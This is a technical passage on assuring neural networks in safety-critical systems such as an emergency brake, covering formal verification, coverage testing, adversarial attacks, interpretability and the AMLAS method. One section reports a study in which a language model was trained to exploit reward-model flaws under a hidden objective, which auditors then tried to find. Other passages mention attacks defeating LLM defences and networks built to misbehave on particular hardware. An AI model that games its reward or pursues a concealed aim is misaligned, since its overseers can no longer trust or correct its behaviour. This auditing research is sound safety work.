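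*Abstract interpretation* gives a one-sided guarantee. It encloses the inputs in a simple shape and pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it still contains every real value. Boxes are the simplest choice and amount to interval arithmetic. A *zonotope* is a shape that also records which quantities vary together. Write $x_1 = 0.05 + 0.05\,\epsilon_1$ and $x_2 = 0.95 + 0.05\,\epsilon_2$, where each $\epsilon$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Then

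$$u = -1.05 + 0.85\,\epsilon_1 - 0.1\,\epsilon_2,$$

whose range is exactly $[-2, -0.1]$. The result is exact only because no first-layer neuron switches within the ball. When neurons do switch, the shape has to grow, and after many layers it may be too large to prove anything.

*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the input box into smaller boxes and bounding each one separately. If we split the range of $x_2$ at 0.95 and repeat the interval calculation for $u$, the upper half gives a maximum of $-0.05$, which is good enough, but the lower half gives 0.05. If we split the lower half again at 0.925, its two parts give $-0.025$ and $-0.075$. The maximum is now negative on all three boxes, which completes the proof that failed with a single box. Splitting $x_1$ first would have been a mistake, because the half with the larger values still gives 0.2. Much of the skill in designing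 a verifier is in choosing the splits.

The method guarantees lower and upper bounds on the true maximum, which converge with more cuts. At the corner $(0.1, 0.9)$, $u = -0.1$, so after three boxes the true maximum must lie between $-0.1$ and $-0.025$. The bounds are still valid if an engineer runs out of time.

Statistical methods sample inputs to estimate the probability of a violation or the size of the Lipschitz constant. They scale well, but a sample can miss a small region of failures. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore offers its probabilistic results as extra information on cases too hard for formal methods, not as a replacement for proof.

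### Why exact answers are expensive

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. The difficulty is finding the right pattern of on and off neurons, since once the pattern is fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is as hard as many notorious puzzles of logic and scheduling for which no fast general method is known. Katz and colleagues had announced the result in 2017 together with Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks, but their proofs had gaps. The argument turns a logical formula into a network whose inputs stand for "true" (1) and "false" (0). A network accepts every number in between as well, and the original construction let some of these through. Sälzer and Lange add a component that computes

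$$\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. The problem remains hard for a network with one layer and a single output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but useful networks have far too many for this to help.

This result concerns the worst case. No method can be fast on every network unless all those other puzzles have fast methods too, but tools may still do well on the networks engineers build.

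### What the tools can do in 2026

According to Huang and colleagues, methods with one-sided guarantees could handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, at a time when leading networks had millions. Since 2020, researchers have measured progress in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, whose organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

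The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions and made no errors.

Progress is clearest in the verification of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons. The first attempts to verify them took between seconds and days per question, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

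| Task | Parameters per network | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Screening sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, with the large network VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
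| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Difficulty depends on the question and the network's operations as well as its size. VGG16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its questions vary only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons unaffected. Transformers, the design behind language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers of the transformer task removed the questions that a simple method could answer, so the percentages don't describe typical images. The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for car makers. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 questions, although the best of the three networks recognises 96% of German test signs.

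Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six such networks, one of which sorts small photographs into ten categories and is trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. It classifies 84% of test images correctly, and for 66% α,β-CROWN could also prove that no such change alters the answer. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57% and 35%. Even for these six networks, 5% of 60,000 questions remained unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) likewise concludes that hard properties often can't be proved on a reasonable computing budget.

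Verifiers are programs too and can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner had one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than any other tool. The designers had removed most questions with a known counterexample, so a false proof on this set would be hard to detect. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

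A correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer, because verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and computers round. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In a common number format, for example, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but switch to harmful behaviour on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested missed it. An accidental failure of this kind would probably be much milder, but a certification authority would still have to ask whether the proof covers the network as installed in the car.

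### A ball around an image is not a safety requirement

Suppose a tool proved that the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the emergency brake from the first section, is robust to changes of up to 1/255 around one test image. The proof would cover changes of up to one brightness level per pixel, which no driver would notice. It wouldn't cover rain, a different coat on the pedestrian, or even the same scene moved one pixel to the right, since that changes many pixels by far more than one level. Huang and colleagues concede that the usual measures of distance between images approximate human perception poorly.

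A network can also be locally robust and still wrong. A detector that misses the pedestrian in every image in the ball satisfies the definition. Researchers avoid this by starting from images that the network classifies correctly, but then the proof holds only near those images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers rarely care about a single ball and want to know about all the relevant ones. Even a long list of test images cannot cover every scene that a car will meet.

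One reply is to verify meaningful input regions, which is easiest when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu questions concern whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, so they are much closer to real requirements. A task from Collins Aerospace covers networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Besides robustness, it includes rules such as requiring the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall within given ranges. Several tools settled all 62 of its questions.

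To verify a network that processes camera images, researchers can use a second network to generate its input images. In one VNN-COMP task, the generator draws a camera view from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance across a range of distances and surroundings. The best tools proved 8 of 21 such claims and refuted 12. These claims make sense to an engineer, but they cover only the images that the generator can draw, and a real camera may produce others.

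Another task uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room, instead of the generator, to calculate views as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 claims on this task, but the camera movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

The sentence-screening task tries something similar with language. Its designers rephrased questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, converted each version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A small network should recognise every point in the box as the same kind of question. It failed in 61% of cases, though some failures may be at points that don't correspond to any actual sentence.

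The more ambitious reply is to start from a requirement on the whole system and work out what the network must satisfy. Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2025) divide this into three proofs. Applied to SMIRK, they would look roughly like this:

1. The *environment proof* shows that the car stops in time if the detector reports every pedestrian early and accurately enough. This is a matter of speeds and braking distances.
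2. The *network proof* shows that the detector gives the right output for every image in some precisely defined set.
3. The *embedding proof* connects the two. It shows that whenever a pedestrian steps into the road, the camera image belongs to that set.

Existing proof assistants, programs that help people write and check mathematical proofs, suit the proof about the environment but can't handle the network as well. Daggitt (2026) warns in a talk that writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash it, because even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. He argues for a specification language that can pass questions about the network to a dedicated verifier. The format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 is a step in this direction, because it can express relations between several networks.

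The embedding proof is manageable when the network's inputs are speeds and distances. For camera images, the proof would need an exact description of every image that can show a pedestrian, a specification that Salay and colleagues doubted anyone could write. The slides list the tool for this proof as "???".

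## Testing, attacks and explanations as evidence

A car maker that can prove little about its pedestrian detector still has to give an authority evidence that the detector is safe. Huang and colleagues review testing, which needs much less computation than verification and works on large networks. They also cover attacks on networks, defences against those attacks, and methods for explaining a network's decisions. All of these can reveal real faults, but the results are much harder to interpret when they reveal none.

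### Coverage criteria for networks

Ten thousand test images tell an engineer little if they all look alike. In conventional software, coverage is a partial check on this, because a line of code that no test has run is certainly untested. *DeepXplore* (2017) carried the idea over to neural networks. Its *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test switches on, meaning that the neuron's output exceeds a threshold $t$. For a test suite $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

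$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Huang and colleagues also describe a neural version of modified condition/decision coverage, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. In *sign-sign coverage*, one variant, the neurons of one layer act as the conditions and those of the next layer as the decisions. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons, one from each layer, if both neurons switch on or off between the inputs while every other neuron in the first layer keeps its on/off state. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million such pairs.

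A tiny network shows how little either criterion may guarantee. Suppose it receives two numbers between 0 and 1: $p$, for how much an object looks like a person, and $c$, for how close it is. The car should brake whenever both exceed 0.5. The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,p-0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,c-0.5), \qquad u = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5,$$

and brakes if $u$ is positive.

| Input $(p, c)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $u$ | Network's answer | Correct answer |
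|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Brake | Brake |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Don't brake | Brake |

With a threshold of zero, the first input alone gives 100% neuron coverage. The first three together give 100% sign-sign coverage, and the network passes all three tests. Yet it fails on the fourth input and on every other input where it should brake but $p + c$ is at most 1.5. These inputs make up half of the region where braking is required. The fourth input activates the same neurons as the first, so neither criterion requires testing it.

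Finer criteria don't necessarily help. *k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range of outputs into $k$ equal sections and requires a test in every one. In this network, tests with $c = 1$ and any value of $p$, plus tests with $p = 1$ and any value of $c$, reach every section of both hidden neurons, yet the network's output is correct on all of them.

### Does coverage predict faults?

The first argument for neuron coverage was that ordinary tests leave room to improve it. A single image can run nearly all of a network's code, but *DeepXplore* reports that a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This advantage depends on the network and on the activation threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 correctly classified texts gave the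 language model BERT full coverage at a threshold of 0.25.

A more direct test is to raise coverage deliberately and count the faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified two attack algorithms so that they also activated idle neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two that steer a car. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the success of the attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that earlier successes came from the search for adversarial examples and that high coverage contributed little.

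Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied the whole cycle of testing and repair. They retrained a network ten times, each time after adding 250 adversarial images to its training data, chosen to raise coverage the most. Coverage rose, but robustness did not rise steadily with it. The correlations between the coverage criteria and eleven measures of robustness all lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

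These experiments count adversarial examples as faults, but a car maker may worry more about ordinary mistakes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) instead groups the ordinary images that a network gets wrong into clusters and counts each cluster as one fault. Retraining results support this way of counting. After retraining on part of a cluster, accuracy on the rest of it rose from zero to between 67% and 69% on average, but accuracy on other clusters rose only to between 28% and 30%. The experiment then used 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, for six combinations of network and data. Coverage correlated with the number of faults only occasionally. A measure of how varied the images are, which does not use the tested network's neurons, correlated with it in all 30 configurations, though the correlations were modest, typically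 about 0.3.

There is less evidence on the neural version of the aviation criterion because it takes a lot of computation. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested it in the form of sign-sign coverage, on one network with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Coverage tended to fall as the share of adversarial images in a test set rose (correlation −0.54).

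Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to new text. They misspelled words in the test texts and compared misspellings that flipped a model's answer with those that didn't. For a model that judges whether two questions are equivalent, writing "Htow" for "How" changes nothing, but "medicwne" for "medicine" makes it treat two different questions as equivalent. Both kinds of misspelling raised coverage, but those that flipped the answer raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average, so most of the gain came from adding new text of any sort. Coverage worked better as a measure of variety, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations.

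### What the defenders reply

Some defenders of coverage testing blame the early criteria and propose better ones. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many criteria, including several that measure whether tests reach neuron states that normal inputs rarely produce, on the theory that errors are more likely there. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions.

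The most ambitious replacement is NLC, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding a test can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two further tests with outputs 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

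A better defence of coverage-guided testing is that it finds different faults from gradient-based attacks. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining a network on gradient-based attacks doesn't repair the defects that coverage-guided tests reveal. Yan and colleagues found the same, and also found that retraining on coverage-guided tests didn't protect against gradient-based attacks. This is a good reason to use both methods to look for faults, but it doesn't make high coverage evidence that few faults remain.

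Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, and they note that researchers also dispute how well code coverage predicts faults. But an unexecuted line of code can also be a sign of a missing requirement or an unwanted function, while an idle neuron can't be, because it doesn't trace back to any requirement.

Coverage of driving conditions is easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues describe a method that divides scenes by features such as weather, landscape and whether the pedestrian is partly hidden. Ten features with three values each give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, too many to stage. But there are only 405 pairs of values from different features, and each scene covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover every pair. Any gap is then a specific untested condition, such as a partly hidden pedestrian in rain.

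### What an attack shows, and what a defence shows

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the network answer wrongly. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It calculates whether the network's error $J$ would grow if each pixel became brighter or darker, then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$r = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

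Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in a label's score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them from black to white would move the score by 0.05. Shifting each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 in the worst direction moves the score by $10{,}000 \times 0.05/255 \approx 2$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.02. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times, adjusting the image whenever needed to keep it within the permitted distance of the original.

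The most common defence, *adversarial training*, trains the network on the worst changes that an attack can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for its error and $y$ for the correct label. Developers cannot calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they use an attack to estimate it.

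An attack can show that a network is not robust by finding a counterexample, but if it fails, it shows only that one search found none. Huang and colleagues therefore say that neither attacks nor defences of this kind give "clear assurance evidence". Even a defence that stopped every known attack may not stop a new one, and most of the defences in their survey that faced attackers with full access to the network later failed.

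Published defences were still failing against adaptive attacks in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to twelve recent defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and proofs give a lower bound. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It correctly classified 74% of images under a standard battery of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. For the network trained to the same tolerance in the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool could prove robustness on only 35% of images. These are different networks, so neither network's true robustness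 necessarily lies between the two figures. But the gap shows how much a developer currently gives up by insisting on proof.

*Certified defences* try to raise the floor. One method that Huang and colleagues describe builds interval arithmetic into the training. It minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y),$$

where $z$ contains the network's ordinary scores and $\hat z$ a pessimistic version. In $\hat z$, the correct label gets the lowest score that the interval bounds allow within the ball, and every other label gets the highest. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between accuracy and provability. Good results in training don't guarantee robustness on every input, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

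Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed a method for networks too large for such bounds, called *randomised smoothing*. It adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label would win on at least a share $p$ of all noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no change smaller than $R$ can alter the result. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$,

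$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. $R$ is the straight-line distance between two images whose colour values run from 0 to 1. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows an attacker to change one colour value completely, or all 150,528 of them by less than one brightness level each.

A certified defence adds to an approval file a result that no later attack within the distance $R$ can overturn. The guarantee is statistical, because developers estimate $p$ from a sample, and it covers the majority vote rather than the original network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. SMIRK has to process ten images a second, so certifying them on the road would take a million runs of the network every second, and engineers would have to certify test images in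 advance.

### Are attacks a matter of safety or security?

Mohseni and colleagues report that engineering guidelines distinguish safety from security by intent. Rain on the lens is a safety hazard, while a sticker designed to fool the camera is a security hazard because someone is deliberately exploiting a weakness. Mohseni and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often use "safety" loosely to mean resistance to attackers, but their own taxonomy of safety techniques includes defences against attack, whether or not an adversary is involved. Huang and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a safety problem from the start.

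The distinction matters because safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying severity by probability. If one scene in a billion triggers an error, the risk may be acceptable, but an attacker who knows about the error can trigger it every time. A network's failure under attack is also poor evidence of how often it will fail in ordinary traffic. In the 10,000-pixel example, the attack moved the score a hundred times as far as random noise of the same size. Early researchers found that random sampling around an image was an inefficient way to find adversarial examples.

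But the same search can expose ordinary weaknesses if the permitted changes occur naturally. Huang and colleagues show a photograph of a car that a leading network labels "dog" after a rotation of at most 30 degrees and a shift of at most three pixels. A slightly crooked camera could cause this kind of change without an attacker. It seems sensible to sort failures by the changes that cause them. Failures caused by rotation, blur or rain belong in the safety argument, along with an estimate of how often those conditions occur, while those caused by designed patterns belong in the security argument, which has to state what an attacker can see and alter. Some of these patterns can fool a network even when printed.

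### Explaining a decision or finding an aim

Many of the methods that Huang and colleagues review explain single decisions. One, LIME, hides different parts of an image, records how the network's score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights are the explanation. A *saliency map* instead colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the score. After a crash, such a map might suggest that the network responded to a shadow beside a pedestrian.

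Engineers also hope that explanations can provide some of the traceability that neural networks lack. Mohseni and colleagues cite a visualisation technique which showed that a network trained to steer a car had learned to use lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles, all sensible cues for steering. They add that nobody has shown such explanations to be complete, and that designers mostly use them to improve networks rather than to support a safety assessment.

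Some explanations don't depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, produced nearly the same map as before, because it largely traces the edges in the image. Such a map could outline a pedestrian accurately even when the network cannot recognise one. An authority should therefore ask for the result of this check before it accepts any saliency map as evidence.

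Alignment researchers use "interpretability" for the more ambitious project of identifying the mechanisms inside a model and any aims of its own that it pursues. A saliency map wouldn't help much with this, since it might show which words in a request led to an odd answer but not what aim, if any, the answer served.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model at the AI developer Anthropic to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some of its training documents claimed, for example, that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and the model began adding chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited supposed flaws that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit.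 Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find it.

The successful teams combined several methods, including searches of the training data and a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to label. In an approval file, such an audit would partly replace the backward check on conventional code, in which engineers look for functions that nobody asked for. Unlike a coverage score or a heat map, it can connect an unwanted behaviour with something inside the model and with the training documents that produced it.

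The audit would provide little evidence about ordinary errors, since a pedestrian detector with no hidden aim may still miss a person in a wheelchair. A clean result also could not show that a model has no hidden aim, because nobody knows how often auditors overlook one. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%, and even that figure is optimistic because it treats three teams studying the same model as independent trials. The objective was also planted, and auditors could find documents describing it in the training data. To estimate a detection rate, developers would have to repeat the exercise on many models with different kinds of planted aims. They would also have to include some models with none, to learn how often auditors report an aim that isn't there.

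## Assurance across the stages of machine learning development

Proofs, tests and explanations all apply to a trained model, but many faults begin earlier, in the choice of data or training objective, and some appear only once the model is in the car. Ashmore and colleagues therefore divide development into four stages, in the order developers work, and list 14 properties, or *desiderata*, that the products of those stages should have. Two of these researchers later helped turn the scheme into AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

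### Four stages and 14 desiderata

In *data management*, developers collect and label data, supplement them where necessary, and pass on separate sets for training and verification. In *model learning*, they choose a type of model, define a *loss function* that measures its errors, and adjust the model to reduce the loss. They then pass on the trained model, or return to data management with a report of where the model falls short. In *model verification*, a team, ideally an independent one, checks the model against its requirements using data not used in training, and passes on the model with a record of the results. In *model deployment*, engineers build the model into a larger system, monitor it and update it.

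| Stage | Desideratum | Meaning | Methods that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant | The data match the behaviour wanted in the intended setting | Trusted sources, planned trials, checks on simulators |
| | Complete | The samples cover the setting's conditions and their combinations | Searches for empty regions, analysis of system failures |
| | Balanced | Each class and feature has enough samples | Counting, extra samples of rare classes |
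| | Accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | Documented labelling, allowance for sensor error |
| Model learning | Performant | The model scores well on measures that matter to the system | Suitable measures, statistical tests, combinations of several models |
| | Robust | It copes with inputs unlike its training data | Altered training images, penalties on complexity, stopping training early |
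| | Reusable | Other systems can use all or part of it | Transfer learning, public collections of models |
| | Interpretable | People can analyse its outputs | Simpler models, explanations added after training |
| Model verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover every requirement, every operating condition and the earlier desiderata | Normal and extreme tests, coverage measures, formal proof |
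| | Contextually relevant | The checks concern things that matter in use, such as rain | Synthetic weather, analysis of what an error does to the system |
| | Comprehensible | The people who rely on the results can understand them | Tables that show what failed cases have in common |
| Model deployment | Fit-for-purpose | The model suits this particular system | Tests on the final hardware, monitoring of inputs |
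| | Tolerated | The system copes with occasional wrong outputs | Monitors, backups, several independent models |
| | Adaptable | Engineers can change the model safely | Controlled updates, variety across a fleet |

A data set is complete if its samples cover the conditions in which the system will work, whereas its balance depends on how the samples compare with one another. A data set with equal numbers of men and women is balanced by gender, but it is far from complete if they are all standing in sunshine.

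Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets of inputs to judge completeness. The *input domain* is everything the model can accept, which for a camera means every possible pattern of pixels. The *operational domain* is the far smaller set of inputs expected in the model's intended use. The *failure domain* contains inputs that result from faults elsewhere in the system, and the *adversarial domain* contains those an attacker might supply. An image taken with a fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain, and one taken through a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain, so developers need images of both.

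Methods are spread less evenly across the field than the table suggests. Ashmore and colleagues found many methods for performance and robustness but few for accuracy, perhaps because researchers mostly reuse standard data sets that others collected and labelled. They found only two methods for updating a model. They also list 35 open challenges, including how to detect a backdoor hidden in training data and how to show that a simulation is realistic enough.

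### A pedestrian detector from the data to the road

Suppose a car maker develops a pedestrian detector for city streets, by day and by night. Only 2% of its images show night scenes, although a quarter of the pedestrians whom the car will meet are out after dark. The detector finds 98% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night. On the car maker's own data it therefore finds

$$0.98 \times 0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.60 \approx 97\%,$$

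but on the road it finds

$$0.75 \times 0.98 + 0.25 \times 0.60 \approx 89\%.$$

Counting the images by time of day would reveal this gap before training starts. Combinations of conditions are harder to check. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical data sets will have gaps, and ask developers to find them and explain why they are acceptable. Some gaps are unavoidable, since nobody can stage a young child running in front of a fast car.

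Simulators can fill gaps in the data, but they leave others. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, and sorted them under Ashmore's four headings. One requires fair representation of both genders, but all the road workers and children in the simulator's catalogue of human figures are male.

During model learning, the car maker uses a loss function that counts every missed pedestrian equally, whether she is 10 metres away or 80. Imagine that two candidate models each face 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres and 1,000 beyond:

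| Model | Missed within 50 m | Missed beyond 50 m | Total missed | Cost if a close miss counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 110 | 430 |

B has the better total, but it misses 8% of the close pedestrians, more than the 7% that SMIRK's requirements allow, and the car has little time to correct those errors. The factor of five is a safety decision that a programmer shouldn't make alone. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's formula for choosing among trained models contains essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of speed signs, where misreading 40 mph as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.

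For verification, the car maker sets aside a random tenth of its images, all from the city where it collected the training data. A good score shows that the detector works on new pictures of that city, but not whether it works with another city's clothing, street furniture or crossings. Even a million more pictures from the same streets wouldn't show that. This verification isn't comprehensive, because it leaves out operating conditions that the car will encounter.

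Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to break the model and to keep the verification data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass a particular difficult image without fixing the underlying weakness. Borg and colleagues partly follow this advice by reserving some human figures for verification, but the same simulator generates all the scenes, so a weakness in its scenery would affect both training and verification.

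Two years after the launch, a supplier replaces the camera with one that processes colour differently, and tells nobody. The new camera works, so it passes its self-test. The detector still receives images in the right format and returns answers, but the answers are worse. Engineers could monitor the images for a change in their statistics, although Ashmore and colleagues note that most such methods need many inputs to detect a change. They also propose a minimum equipment list, which specifies what must be present and working before anyone uses the system. If the list included the approved camera and its software version, the car could detect the replacement the first time it started with the new camera.

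*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an updated account of AMLAS, adds a log of all the developers' assumptions about sensors, processors and software libraries. In its example, the car's small computer needs a lighter library than the one used in training and stores the network's weights less precisely, so the engineers have to repeat the verification on the car's own hardware.

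### From hazards to requirements

Ashmore and colleagues take the model's requirements as given. AMLAS adds two stages before data management in which engineers derive these requirements from the hazards of the whole system. Suppose the hazard is that the car hits somebody at a crossing. Engineers first require that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. They write this requirement without reference to machine learning, and could make it weaker if a radar or a human driver provided a reliable second check.

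Engineers then translate the safety requirement into terms that developers can measure. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the model must detect people in the defined area with at least 93% accuracy and locate them to within five pixels. It must do so in all the lighting the system will encounter and whatever a person's pose. These requirements determine what the data must include, such as images from every time of day.

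The remaining four stages match Ashmore's. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template for one part of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. If the model has to work in all lighting, the argument about data needs a requirement for night images and a validation result showing that the data set contains enough of them. The car maker with 2% night images would have to collect more or justify the shortage in writing. That justification could still be weak, but an assessor would know where to find it.

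The weak point is translating hazards into numerical targets. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% accuracy target from the AMLAS example and checked by experiment that it suited their system, but they didn't calculate it from an acceptable collision rate. They also borrowed the 10% limit on oversized boxes around pedestrians, but they apply it to the labels in the data, whereas Hawkins and colleagues apply it to the model's output. Accurate labels help a model draw accurate boxes but don't guarantee them.

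Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from an acceptable risk instead. His example system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Aviation guidance would accept losing this warning about once in 1,000 flight hours, because the loss has minor consequences. From an analysis of how the system can fail, Pai allocates 4 in 10,000 flights of that risk to missed signs. He then halves this figure because an average flight passes two signs.

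The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection. Suppose it needs six, and the network misses the sign in each image with probability $q$, independently of the others. The probability of missing the sign altogether is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{12}{i}(1-q)^i q^{12-i},$$

which stays below 2 in 10,000 as long as $q$ is no more than about 12%. A network that misses one image in eight sounds poor, but here it would very nearly do. As with SMIRK's runs of five images, though, independence is a generous assumption. If all 12 images fail together, the network can afford to miss only 0.02% of them.

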